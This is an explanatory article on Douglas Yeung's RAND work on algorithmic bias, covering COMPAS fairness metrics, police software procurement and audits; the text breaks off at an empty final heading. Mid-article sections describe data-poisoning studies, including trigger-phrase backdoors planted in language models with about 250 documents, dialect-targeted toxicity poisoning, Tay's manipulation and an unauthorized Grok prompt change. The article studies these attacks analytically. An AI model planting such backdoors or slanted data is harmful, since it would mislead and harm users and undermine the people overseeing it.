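# Douglas Yeung on algorithmic bias and AI policy

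## Who Douglas Yeung is and what biased algorithms are

Douglas Yeung is a behavioral scientist at RAND, a nonprofit American research organization that studies public policy. In October 2018 Scientific American also listed Yeung on the faculty of RAND's graduate school, then called the Pardee RAND Graduate School and now the RAND School of Public Policy. By June 2023 Yeung was a senior behavioral scientist. AI is a fairly small part of Yeung's work. Rankless' *Douglas Yeung*, an automatically compiled profile and so a rough guide at best, lists 36 papers, with public health policy, the military and disaster management as recurring topics. Behavioral science is the study of how people judge, decide and act, alone and in groups, so Yeung's writings on AI deal more with the people around the technology than with its code.

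Those writings run from 2018 to 2024. Three are op-eds, short opinion pieces for the general press, and two are research that Yeung wrote with co-authors:

- October 19, 2018, op-ed: Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, on AI that somebody has biased on purpose.
- May 14, 2020, research: Yeung, Balebako and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Technologies*, examined privacy and bias in systems that identify people on camera.
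- 2021, research: a RAND paper on bias in police software.
- June 21, 2023, op-ed in USA Today: RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), on public distrust of AI.
- 2024, op-ed: San Francisco Chronicle's *AI companies say safety is a priority. It’s not*, on dissent inside AI companies. RAND summarized it in its newsletter of July 18 that year.

RAND's research reports carry more weight than the 2018 Scientific American piece. RAND puts its reports through peer review, while Scientific American ran the piece on a blog network with a note that it reflected the author's views.

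### How bias gets into a system

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that a computer system's outputs create for some groups of people. Every prediction tool makes mistakes, but a tool is called biased when its mistakes, or the harms they cause, affect one group more than another.

Some software, for example, estimates whether a person under arrest will be arrested again. Its developers collect records of past defendants, with details such as age, address and earlier arrests, and whether each person was later arrested again. A machine-learning program searches these records, called the training data, for the combination of details that best matches the outcomes, then applies the resulting rule to new people.

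Race can affect an algorithm's results even when it isn't an input. Grunfeld (2017) gives the example of ZIP codes in *The Intersection of Algorithms and an Individual's Rights*. If police have arrested residents of historically Black neighborhoods more often, partly because of racially biased policing, an address alone can raise a defendant's score. Training data can also leave people out. In a 2018 op-ed, Yeung mentions face recognition systems whose developers relied mainly on photos of white men, and which are poor at identifying women and people with darker skin. Adding photos of the missing groups should help with face recognition, but adding arrest records from the same police force would mostly repeat the same skew.

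Small errors can also grow. If software sends patrols to a district and the arrests they make there go into the next round of training data, the district will look more dangerous even if nothing about it has changed. William Welser, a RAND researcher whom Grunfeld quotes, warned that an initial difference of 1 or 2 percent can lead to larger problems over time, without a clear trail of what went wrong.

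Bias can also enter through the choice of what to predict. Courts would like to know who will commit a crime, but the available data show who was arrested. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) point out that most tests of risk assessment tools in effect treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending, despite longstanding doubts about this assumption. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool that predicted arrest perfectly would still overstate that group's offending. Checking the tool against arrest records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the records contain the same distortion.

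Bias can also come from how people use a system. Yeung's 2020 report sorts face recognition systems by whether the subject consents and by whether the system compares one image with one stored image or searches among many. A passport check at a border, which involves consent and a single comparison, is both the most accurate kind of use and the least risky for privacy. Picking a face out of an airport crowd is the least accurate and carries high privacy risk. RAND's summary puts these findings under a heading about a "trade-off between accuracy and privacy", which fits this ranking poorly because the best systems do well on both. Yeung and colleagues' list of warning signs includes human interpretation of results, which can introduce its own bias, and the lack of accessible redress after a wrong match.

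The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault someone else committed. The case began with a false match, but he was jailed because police and prosecutors acted on it.

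### What RAND had already argued in 2017

RAND researchers had written about much of this before Yeung's first op-ed on the subject. In their 2017 report *An Intelligence in Our Image*, Osoba and Welser argued that the public credits algorithms with an unearned "aura of objectivity and infallibility." They regarded software as a necessary tool for a modern society, since it can process streams of data that people cannot. But they objected that most such systems are black boxes, whose reasoning outsiders cannot inspect, and that some had already produced different outcomes for different groups.

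Herold (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias a Rising Concern for Ed-Tech Field, RAND Researchers Say*, summarizes the causes of algorithmic bias that the RAND researchers identified. Programmers have biases they may be unaware of, the profession is far less diverse than the populations its products affect, and the training data are also biased. The researchers wrote that "an artificial agent is only as good as the data it learns from." One of their examples was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to learn conversation from Twitter users but soon began producing racist abuse, without Microsoft intending it.

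Osoba told Herold that developers should make their algorithms more transparent at the start and test them for disparate impact afterwards. Disparate impact means unequal effects of a rule on protected groups, whether or not anyone intended them. Welser, speaking about educational software, thought it was too early to regulate the field or require such tests for all products, but wanted a shared idea of when to run them, such as whether to test when 300 children use a product or when 100,000 do.

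Yeung's 2018 op-ed reports similar fixes that other people had proposed: a more diverse workforce, broader training data and more transparent algorithms. Yeung added that somebody might introduce the bias deliberately.

A disparate impact test compares outcomes, so it has the large practical advantage of needing no proof of motive. But somebody has to decide which outcomes to compare, and in 2016 that question became central to a public dispute over a tool called COMPAS.

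### COMPAS and the rival meanings of "biased"

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product, used in many American states, that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A judge sees the score but makes the decision. In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after a COMPAS assessment. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the developer kept its method a trade secret, and that the method had racially discriminatory effects.

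The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016. It found that the sentencing judge had given the score "little or no weight" and would have imposed the same sentence without it. But as Grunfeld recounts, the court shared several of the worries. The developer had built COMPAS to guide treatment and parole conditions, not sentencing, and had used a national sample that might not fit Wisconsin. The court required written warnings that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

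Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court answered that this made the tool more accurate. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* explains that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a tool that ignored gender would tend to rate women as more dangerous than they are. The case therefore involves two meanings of "biased". On Loomis's view, a tool is biased if it treats otherwise identical people differently because of gender, while the court reasoned that ignoring gender would make the predictions worse.

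The racial dispute was similar but involved a different pair of measures. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new criminal charges within two years. In *Machine Bias* (2016), it treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its main evidence was the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS wrongly flagged. That rate was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants.

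Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally predictive for both races. If a judge sees a flagged defendant, the chance that this person will reoffend is about the same whether the defendant is Black or white. ProPublica's own data largely bear this out:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate (new charge within two years) | 51% | 39% |
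| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool missed | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

Both sides had their numbers right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why the two findings can coexist, using an identity that holds for any group and any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

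FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate and p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag.

For example, suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 60 percent of them, or 300. Since only 60 percent of its flags are correct, it must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent.

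In the second group, 30 percent reoffend. The tool again catches 60 percent of them, or 180 people, and at the same PPV it wrongly flags 120 others. Those 120 are about 17 percent of the 700 people who don't reoffend. The tool has the same PPV and catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, yet people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group.

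A developer could equalize the false positive rates, but the tool's flags would then be less reliable for the second group. To reach a 40 percent false positive rate in that group while still catching 180 reoffenders, the tool would have to produce 280 false alarms. Only 39 percent of its flags would then be correct, compared with 60 percent in the first group. A tool that catches any reoffenders cannot equalize PPV, FNR and FPR across groups unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never raises a false alarm.

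This does not explain the whole gap in Broward County. COMPAS also missed 48 percent of white reoffenders but 28 percent of Black ones. If it had missed 28 percent in both groups and its other figures had stayed the same, the white false positive rate would be about 32 percent under the identity. That is still below the Black rate of 45 percent, but much closer to it than the actual white rate of 23 percent.

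Arithmetic also can't settle which measure to prefer. The false positive rate matters most to a defendant who would not reoffend but may lose their freedom because of a wrong score. Equal predictive value matters to a judge, who needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone. A defender of COMPAS can fairly object that false positive rates rise with a group's reoffending rate even when the tool estimates each person's risk correctly, so a gap between groups is weak evidence that the tool is faulty. Critics can reasonably answer that the reoffending rate p in these data is based on criminal charges. If police and prosecutors pursue Black suspects more readily, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects their conduct, and equal predictive value on such data is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems.

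Removing "bias" from a system therefore requires somebody to choose a measure and accept a worse result on another. Yeung's op-eds don't make that choice. In the 2018 piece, Yeung writes that "Any bias is a concern". Its opening example, algorithms that wrongly predict that Black defendants will commit crimes, concerns false positives, but Yeung doesn't propose the false positive rate as the standard. The 2023 op-ed mentions algorithms biased against minorities or conservative voices only as something the public hears about, and the 2024 op-ed is about how companies treat their critics. In the 2020 report, Yeung and colleagues do name a measure. They recommend that designers of security systems set thresholds with "acceptable rates of false-positive facial matches", but they don't specify what rate is acceptable or whether it has to be the same for every group.

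## The 2018 article on AI made biased on purpose

In *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, published in Scientific American, Yeung warned that people might bias AI systems deliberately, whereas most discussion of algorithmic bias assumes it is unintentional. They could do this by slipping slanted examples into a system's training data, which computer scientists call data poisoning. Yeung acknowledged that US intelligence officials had already warned that attackers might secretly access and alter data.

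Yeung imagines four kinds of attacker, two of them companies. A company might want to discriminate in lending or hiring without appearing to, and Yeung cites a US government study's warning that biased algorithms could hide this. Browsing and shopping habits, which commercial data brokers collect, could stand in for race, as ZIP codes can. A company might also release biased data, hoping that competitors would train on it and end up with worse products and less trust from customers. This seems the least likely of the four, because the competitors would have to use a rival's data without checking it.

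The other two attackers are political. Hate groups or advocacy groups might want algorithms that target or exclude people by race, gender or religion, or that help justify excluding them. Foreign states might use biased systems to undermine a government's legitimacy or sharpen public divisions, much as they have reportedly done with social media posts about race. A biased benefits system, for example, would serve a foreign state's purpose only if people found out about the bias. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) later described much the same motive in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, writing that an adversary could make a government agency's models appear unfair to damage their credibility.

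### Why motive is hard to prove

Yeung thinks it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for these attacks because so much data is already biased. An attacker could train a system on a dataset they know is skewed, then claim ignorance if someone noticed.

For example, suppose a lender has records of 100 past borrowers from one group, 80 of whom repaid. Its software uses a crude rule, approving new applicants from a group only if at least 70 percent of the group's past borrowers repaid. An attacker relabels 30 of the 80 repaid loans as defaults. The recorded repayment rate falls to 50 percent, so the software rejects every new applicant from the group, even though the actual repayment rate is still 80 percent.

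Now suppose there was no attacker. Thirty of the borrowers paid a few weeks late, and loan officers recorded them as defaults while forgiving the same delay in other customers. The file again shows 50 repayments and 50 defaults. An attack and past discrimination would produce exactly the same file, so reading it can't show which one happened. Someone who put the odds of an attack rather than past discrimination at 1 to 20 before opening the file should keep the same odds afterwards.

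Evidence from outside the file, such as bank statements showing that all 80 people paid, would expose the false labels in both stories. An old backup might also show that somebody changed 30 entries in one night. But an attacker who only chose a dataset that was already skewed would leave no altered entries to find, so Yeung's point about deniability is strongest for an attack without tampering.

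Yeung concludes that malice would be hard to prove and therefore hard to deter, but that "motivation may be beside the point" because bias of any origin is a structural flaw in systems that society relies on. This seems right for the rejected applicants, since the lender has to correct the same 30 labels whether or not the bias was deliberate.

The conclusion is less convincing for whoever has to prevent the next case, because an attacker might study the lender's checks in order to get around them, which careless loan officers don't do. Mehrabi and colleagues simulated this in their experiments by planting only records that a detector of unusual data would accept.

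Methods for correcting accidental bias can also fail against an attacker. *FR-Train* (2020) describes a test much like the loan example, in which researchers poisoned 10 percent of the training data by flipping labels within one group. An established method for training fairer models then produced less accurate and less fair results. *Fairis* (2026), which concerns models that several parties train together, cites an attack that FairFed, a method meant to keep such training fair, did not contain. The attack increased the disparity between groups by up to 90 percent.

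### What poisoning experiments have shown

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tried to make prediction models as unfair as possible by gender, using three standard datasets on German credit, drug use and COMPAS reoffending scores. Their program trains a stand-in model and looks for people whose predictions don't yet follow their gender. It adds copies of those people's records with labels that do follow gender, then repeats the process.

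For logistic regression, a common type of model, the gap between men and women in favorable predictions on the COMPAS data grew by 77 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 28 points. Accuracy fell by more than 18 points in all but one of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. In that exception, it fell by only 4 points, but the gap grew by just 11.

In their abstract, Chan and Tong describe injecting "a small fraction" of crafted data, but they got these results by adding as many planted records as there were real ones, or 5,771 for COMPAS. An attacker with that much access could probably do harm in simpler ways. Chan and Tong also recognize that a victim may not deploy a model that has become noticeably worse. Their results are good evidence that poisoning can produce extreme unfairness, but much weaker evidence that it could do so unnoticed.

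Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a language model takes about the same number of documents however much text it learns from. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, poisoning the largest models would take an impractical number of documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase.

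The attack needed more than 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues tested attacks that made models produce gibberish or switch from English to German and, at a later stage of training, attacks that made them comply with harmful requests. They did not test social bias, which might be harder to plant. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so nothing else in the data contradicts what the model learns from the planted documents, but a planted stereotype about women would have to compete with a vast number of ordinary sentences about women. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the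 language-switching attack, and they didn't assess whether such attacks survive the safety training that companies normally add.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, come closer to Yeung's concern. They gave small Llama models additional training that included toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. With about 40 such examples, or 1 percent of the training data, the smallest model became markedly more toxic toward that dialect. Its replies to standard English changed comparatively little, so a company that tested only in standard English could easily miss the problem. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that stereotypes can pass into a model even through training data that looks harmless.

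These results make Yeung's warning more plausible than it was in 2018, when Yeung offered no experiment to support it. But the results come from small models, and researchers who control the training data have a much easier job than an outsider would.

### Deliberate and accidental harm outside the laboratory

Records of real incidents suggest that accidents are the larger problem. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) classified a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports, and found that most were unintentional. The largest category, with 89 cases, was AI failure, meaning errors, malfunctions or biased output that nobody intended. Other unintended harm came from poor human oversight and from using a working system in the wrong setting. The intentional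 categories were systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and cyberattacks on AI.

This comparison doesn't show how often the kind of attack Yeung described occurs. Hoffmann treated unclear cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, so a successful attack with plausible deniability would count as an accident. The cyberattack category also excludes most poisoning of training data because it covers only attacks on systems already in use.

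Hoffmann gives more weight to motive than Yeung does. In Hoffmann's view, knowing who meant harm allows a targeted response, while unintended harm usually calls for several measures by different people. A lender needs better security if an outsider altered its records, but it needs to change how its loan officers work if they were unfair.

Some of Hoffmann's deliberate cases resemble Yeung's scenarios. The online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have been accused of rigging search and recommendation algorithms to favor their own products. The alleged victims were competing sellers, not a racial or religious group, but the rankings would have hidden an unfair business practice behind software, as Yeung feared. Antisemitic groups labeled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller" so that Google's image search would show them to anyone who typed those words. No such product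 existed, so the search engine had little else to show. On TikTok, right-wing trolls mass-reported posts by minority creators to trigger automatic removal.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay can count as a case of both accidental and deliberate bias, because Microsoft didn't want it to produce racist abuse but some of the people talking to it did. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) gives Tay as an example of purposeful poisoning by trolls and notes that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

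A later incident shows another way to slant a system. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said the change had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had explained an incident that February in the same way.

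Grok's slant was deliberate and documented, but it came from a changed prompt rather than poisoned data. A prompt of this kind is a written instruction that the model receives along with users' questions. Changing it doesn't alter what the model has learned, so xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old text, and it could tell almost to the minute when the change was made. Poisoned data affects the model's learned parameters, where no single line contains the slant, and removing it may require finding the bad examples and training again. An insider can change a prompt much more easily than poison the data, but a prompt change is also much easier to trace.

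### Would the proposed fixes work?

In the Scientific American piece, Yeung reports three fixes that other people have proposed for unintentional bias: diverse workforces, wider data and transparency. Yeung also mentions calls for legislation and tech companies' promises of unconscious bias training, but doesn't recommend any of these measures. The piece ends with Yeung's own, more general recommendation that society keep examining how it uses algorithms and what outcomes they produce, and that it identify and address bias in both the developers and the data. Yeung doesn't explain how measures against accidental bias would stop an attacker.

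Collecting data from more sources would help in some cases. In the loan example, the lender could add honest records of other borrowers from the same group, 80 percent of whom repaid. With 100 more borrowers, the recorded repayment rate rises from 50 to 65 percent, still below the cut-off. With 200 more, it reaches 70 percent, and the software approves the group again. But files from lenders with the same unfair habits would add little, just as more arrest records from the same police force would. Adding good data also seems to offer little protection against the trigger-phrase attack that Souly and colleagues tested, and using more sources could give an attacker more places to plant bad data.

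Transparency has similar limits. If the lender published its rule, applicants would learn that a 50 percent repayment rate had ruled them out, but not that 30 of the labels were false. To discover that, somebody would have to check the records against actual payments. Grok's prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where outsiders can look for slanted instructions, but they can't use the prompts to detect slanted training data.

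The case for a diverse workforce is that people from different backgrounds may notice different problems. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) with about 400 machine learning engineers, most of whom were taking a university bootcamp and 60 of whom were freelancers. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's math performance from biographical details like those on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

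The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The first received training data with realistic gaps in who was included.
- The second received data without those gaps.
- The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps.

Better data made the most difference. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. Most didn't follow its advice, though, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

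Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed less implicit gender bias on a psychological test wrote less biased code. But engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men.

The reason is that averaging removes less error when the engineers' errors are more correlated. If two engineers' errors have the same variance v and a correlation of r, their average error has a variance of v(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore removes only 10 percent of the variance when the correlation is 0.8, but 40 percent when it is 0.2. (These correlations are illustrative, not from the experiment.) However, averaging won't remove a bias that both engineers share, such as underestimating women's scores by five points.

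The experiment is fairly strong evidence for the part of Yeung's conclusion about data, and weaker evidence for the part about developers. Only about 5 percent of the engineers (roughly 20 people) were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for those groups. The researchers also chose the task and supplied the data, but a diverse team might be most useful earlier, when someone can still object that the data leave people out or that the company shouldn't build the product.

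### Who builds AI, and compared with whom

Women are still a minority in AI. WomenTech Network cites a Stanford AI Index estimate that women were 34.3 percent of American AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025. It also cites LinkedIn's finding that women were 26 percent of new hires in American AI jobs that year, compared with 50 percent of other new hires. If the two figures are based on roughly the same definition of AI jobs, recent hiring is lowering women's share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gender gaps among AI researchers and developers as "deeply entrenched". The Star's *Tech's diversity crisis is baking bias into AI systems* adds that men hold 80 percent of tenured positions in university AI departments worldwide, and that a 2022 analysis of census data found Black and Hispanic people underrepresented in the AI workforce.

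Whether a group is underrepresented depends on which population is used for comparison. Four years before Yeung's op-ed, RAND social scientists Lawrence Hanser and Nelson Lim argued in *The Realities of Silicon Valley's Lack of Workforce Diversity* (RAND, 2014) that an employer should compare its staff with the people qualified for its entry-level jobs, not with the whole population. Their example was the US Air Force. Black people made up about 14 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 but an estimated 6 percent of those qualified to become officers, largely because officers need a college degree. An officer corps that was 6 percent Black would therefore match the qualified population but fall far below the Black share of all Americans that age.

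Hanser and Lim concluded that the important questions were why minorities lag in educational development and why different groups choose different careers. They held society responsible for fixing this but left open what responsibilities companies have.

Their benchmark is reasonable for judging whether an employer hires fairly, but less useful for judging whether the product treats people fairly, which is Yeung's concern. A company could hire in exact proportion to the qualified applicants and still have nobody on its team who would notice that its face recognition fails on darker skin. For Yeung's purpose, it is more relevant to compare the team with the people on whom the company's customers will use the system.

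The qualified population also depends partly on what employers do. *Perspectives on Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion*, a 2021 RAND volume on the Air Force edited by Yeung and Lim, places more responsibility on the employer than Hanser and Lim had. It reports that the Air Force's own recruiting, testing and training of pilots put structural barriers in the way of women and minorities. Most Air Force generals have traditionally come from the ranks of pilots. The RAND team found "no quick wins or shortcuts", but recommended better tests of leadership ability and bringing more women and minority students into pilot training.

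## The 2021 RAND paper on police software and the oversight of government AI

The 2018 op-ed asked society to keep watch over algorithms. In 2021, Yeung and three RAND colleagues, Khan, Kalra and Osoba, wrote *Identifying Systemic Bias in the Acquisition of Machine Learning Decision Aids for Law Enforcement Applications* for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), at a research center that RAND runs for the department. A decision aid is software whose output informs a human decision without formally making it, as a COMPAS score does for a judge.

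The paper divides the purchase and use of such software into five steps:

1. Acquisition planning, when the agency works out what it needs.
2. Solicitation and selection, when it invites bids and chooses a vendor.
3. Development, when the vendor builds or adapts the system.
4. Delivery, when the agency receives it.
5. Deployment, maintenance and sustainment, when officers use it and somebody keeps it running.

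Bias can enter the system itself during development and deployment. The other three steps influence how much bias gets in, so the four researchers want agencies to deal with it at every step.

For law enforcement, they suggest that DHS set standards for measuring bias, train its personnel in AI and count all the costs of biased outcomes. Counting those costs could change which product looks cheapest. For example, if one tool costs $100,000 less than another but leads to 20 more wrongful detentions, each of which does $10,000 of harm, it is $100,000 more expensive overall, although most of the harm would never appear in the agency's software budget.

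The paper also lists four more general measures:

- tracking performance and reporting it separately for each group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation
- certification labels on machine-learning resources
- impact assessments, which examine whom a system might harm
- continuous red-teaming, in which people keep trying to make the system fail

Most of these measures work the same way whether or not anyone intended the bias. Red-teaming comes closest to addressing the deliberate attacker described in the 2018 op-ed, because testers can try an attacker's methods.

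The recommendations leave much of the work to the buyer, even though the vendor may have introduced the bias. That's sensible for a paper written for DHS, but the five steps are only a "notional" framework, and listing places to look for bias doesn't show that agencies will look there or find it. In December 2024, Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance* reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. DHS was developing policies on bias in its AI technologies but still had none for assessing bias across all the detection, observation and monitoring technology it used.

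### What a buyer can ask for before it signs

A vendor has good reason to answer questions while it wants a contract, and may have less once it has been paid. A court system could refuse to buy a tool like COMPAS, whose method is secret, but a defendant such as Loomis has no such choice.

Federal purchasing rules make the timing even more important. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a federal agency can judge bids only by the criteria in its solicitation, the document that invites them. If an agency asks only for a fast, cheap face recognition system, it can't mark down a bid because the product makes more mistakes on darker skin. To consider those mistakes, the agency has to request information about them, and say that it will count, before vendors bid.

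RAND's *How Should the U.S. Government Buy AI Tools?* (2023) suggests that vendors should be able to describe where their training data came from and how they collected it. Government buyers should be able to judge how closely the people in the data match the people on whom the agency will use the system. This comparison might have given early warning that CBP One, a DHS app that uses face recognition to identify asylum applicants, was worse at recognizing those with darker skin.

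Government buyers have many chances to question the contractors who help develop their AI systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined agencies' own lists of their AI uses, in which most entries omit the developer. Contractors helped develop 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies reported this information. But buyers also need staff who can understand the contractors' answers, and the federal government posted only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when the report was published.

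### A Chicago forecasting tool, step by step

In 2022, Rotaru and colleagues at the University of Chicago published an algorithm that predicts where and when crime will occur in the city. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people about it, mostly from the Chicago area, including police officers, researchers and community organizers. No police department had deployed the algorithm yet, but officers said they wanted to acquire it. The five steps of the 2021 paper can therefore serve as a checklist for a purchase Chicago might have made.

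During planning, the police would have to decide what the tool was for. Rotaru and colleagues intended it for forecasting crime and auditing the police. They had found that when crime rose in wealthier neighborhoods, arrests rose too, while in poorer neighborhoods arrest rates fell without a matching fall in crime. They called this enforcement bias and suggested redistributing patrols according to need. Yet one of the tool's developers didn't want police to use it directly to allocate patrols. An academic whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed thought nobody needed an algorithm to reach these conclusions, and deciding not to buy a tool costs the least during planning.

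The solicitation would then have to define a good forecast. One measure the developers used is the predictive accuracy index, which divides the share of crimes inside the predicted hotspots by the share of the city those hotspots cover. If the hotspots cover 5 percent of the city and contain 20 percent of its crimes, the index is 20/5, or 4. But a tool could forecast well in some districts, miss most crime in others, and still score 4. A buyer who wanted to detect this would have to ask for the index for each district.

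The main problem during development would be the data. The algorithm learns from logs of reported crimes, and its developers acknowledge that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls" can reliably remove the biases in them. Police records can also be false. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, describes predictive policing systems built on data from departments with histories of falsified reports, planted evidence and unconstitutional searches.

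Some falsified records would defeat the checks that the 2021 paper recommends. One researcher told Ziosi and Pruss that several law enforcement agencies in Louisiana had targeted Latino people but recorded them as white on tickets to hide the discrimination. Suppose police ticket 100 Latino and 50 white drivers but record 40 of the Latino drivers as white. The file then shows 60 Latino and 90 white drivers, so even a careful comparison by ethnicity would find the opposite of what happened. Yeung warned about this kind of deliberate tampering in 2018, though in this case the police themselves are doing it.

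The city would need someone who could tell, at delivery, whether the product worked. The academic who thought the algorithm unnecessary has a PhD and studies such questions for a living, but reported barely understanding how its developers had reached their conclusions. A police officer didn't understand the algorithm either, but found that reassuring because it suggested that "smarter minds" had built it. An officer with that attitude is unlikely to question a bad forecast.

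Chicago's earlier purchases show what can go wrong after a system is deployed. In 2012 its police began using the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their likelihood of committing or suffering violence. They dropped it only in 2019, after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. In 2018 they adopted ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. Investigations found that it was also inaccurate and worsened the overpolicing of neighborhoods of color, and the city later announced that it would end the contract by September 2024. Both cases support the 2021 paper's argument for tracking a system's performance for as long as it is used, though tracking helps only if somebody has the authority to act on bad results.

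### What an audit can miss

An algorithm audit is a structured test of a system's data, outputs or effects against a stated standard. In another op-ed, RAND's *Americans Need to Know How the Government Will Use AI* (2024), Yeung and fellow RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describe a survey of 2,800 American adults they carried out for DHS in 2021. The safeguards that mattered to respondents included regular audits of whether a technology was accurate and whether it had a disparate impact. But an audit's result can depend heavily on how the auditor groups the data.

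Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives an example from hiring. The researchers obtained one vendor's recommendations on 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers, for about 1,700 job postings. They applied the four-fifths rule, a US employment test that flags a position if the tool recommends a group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-recommended group.

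The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the positions, but when they looked at each position separately, 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool failed the test for their group. If the tool had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most-favored group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

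Both results can be true because disparities in opposite directions can cancel out across jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the tool recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones. For a finance job with the same numbers of applicants, it recommends 20 Black and 40 white applicants. Across both jobs, it recommends 80 of 200 people from each group, so the overall rates are equal. But Black applicants for the finance job are half as likely to be recommended as white applicants, well below the four-fifths threshold.

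Testing each position separately also has a weakness, because a small posting can fail by chance. If ten people from each group apply, and five from one group and three from the other are recommended, the second group's rate is 60 percent of the first's, below the four-fifths threshold. This is less of a worry here, where postings averaged more than 2,300 applications, but it would matter for a small employer.

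The researchers also found a problem that an audit of a single employer would not reveal. People who applied for several positions screened by this vendor were rejected from all of them more often than if each decision had been independent. Among people who sent four applications, 10 percent were rejected every time. If four employers each reject half of all applicants independently, for example, about 6 percent of people will be rejected by all four (0.5⁴). If the four use identical scores and the same cut-off, 50 percent will be rejected by all four.

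Weak candidates tend to be rejected everywhere even when employers judge them separately, so shared software isn't the only possible explanation for universal rejections. The researchers compared their results with an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, where they found no excess of universal rejections. This supports their explanation but probably doesn't settle the matter, because applications written for a study may well vary less in quality than real ones.

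### Algorithms, human judgment and the right to appeal

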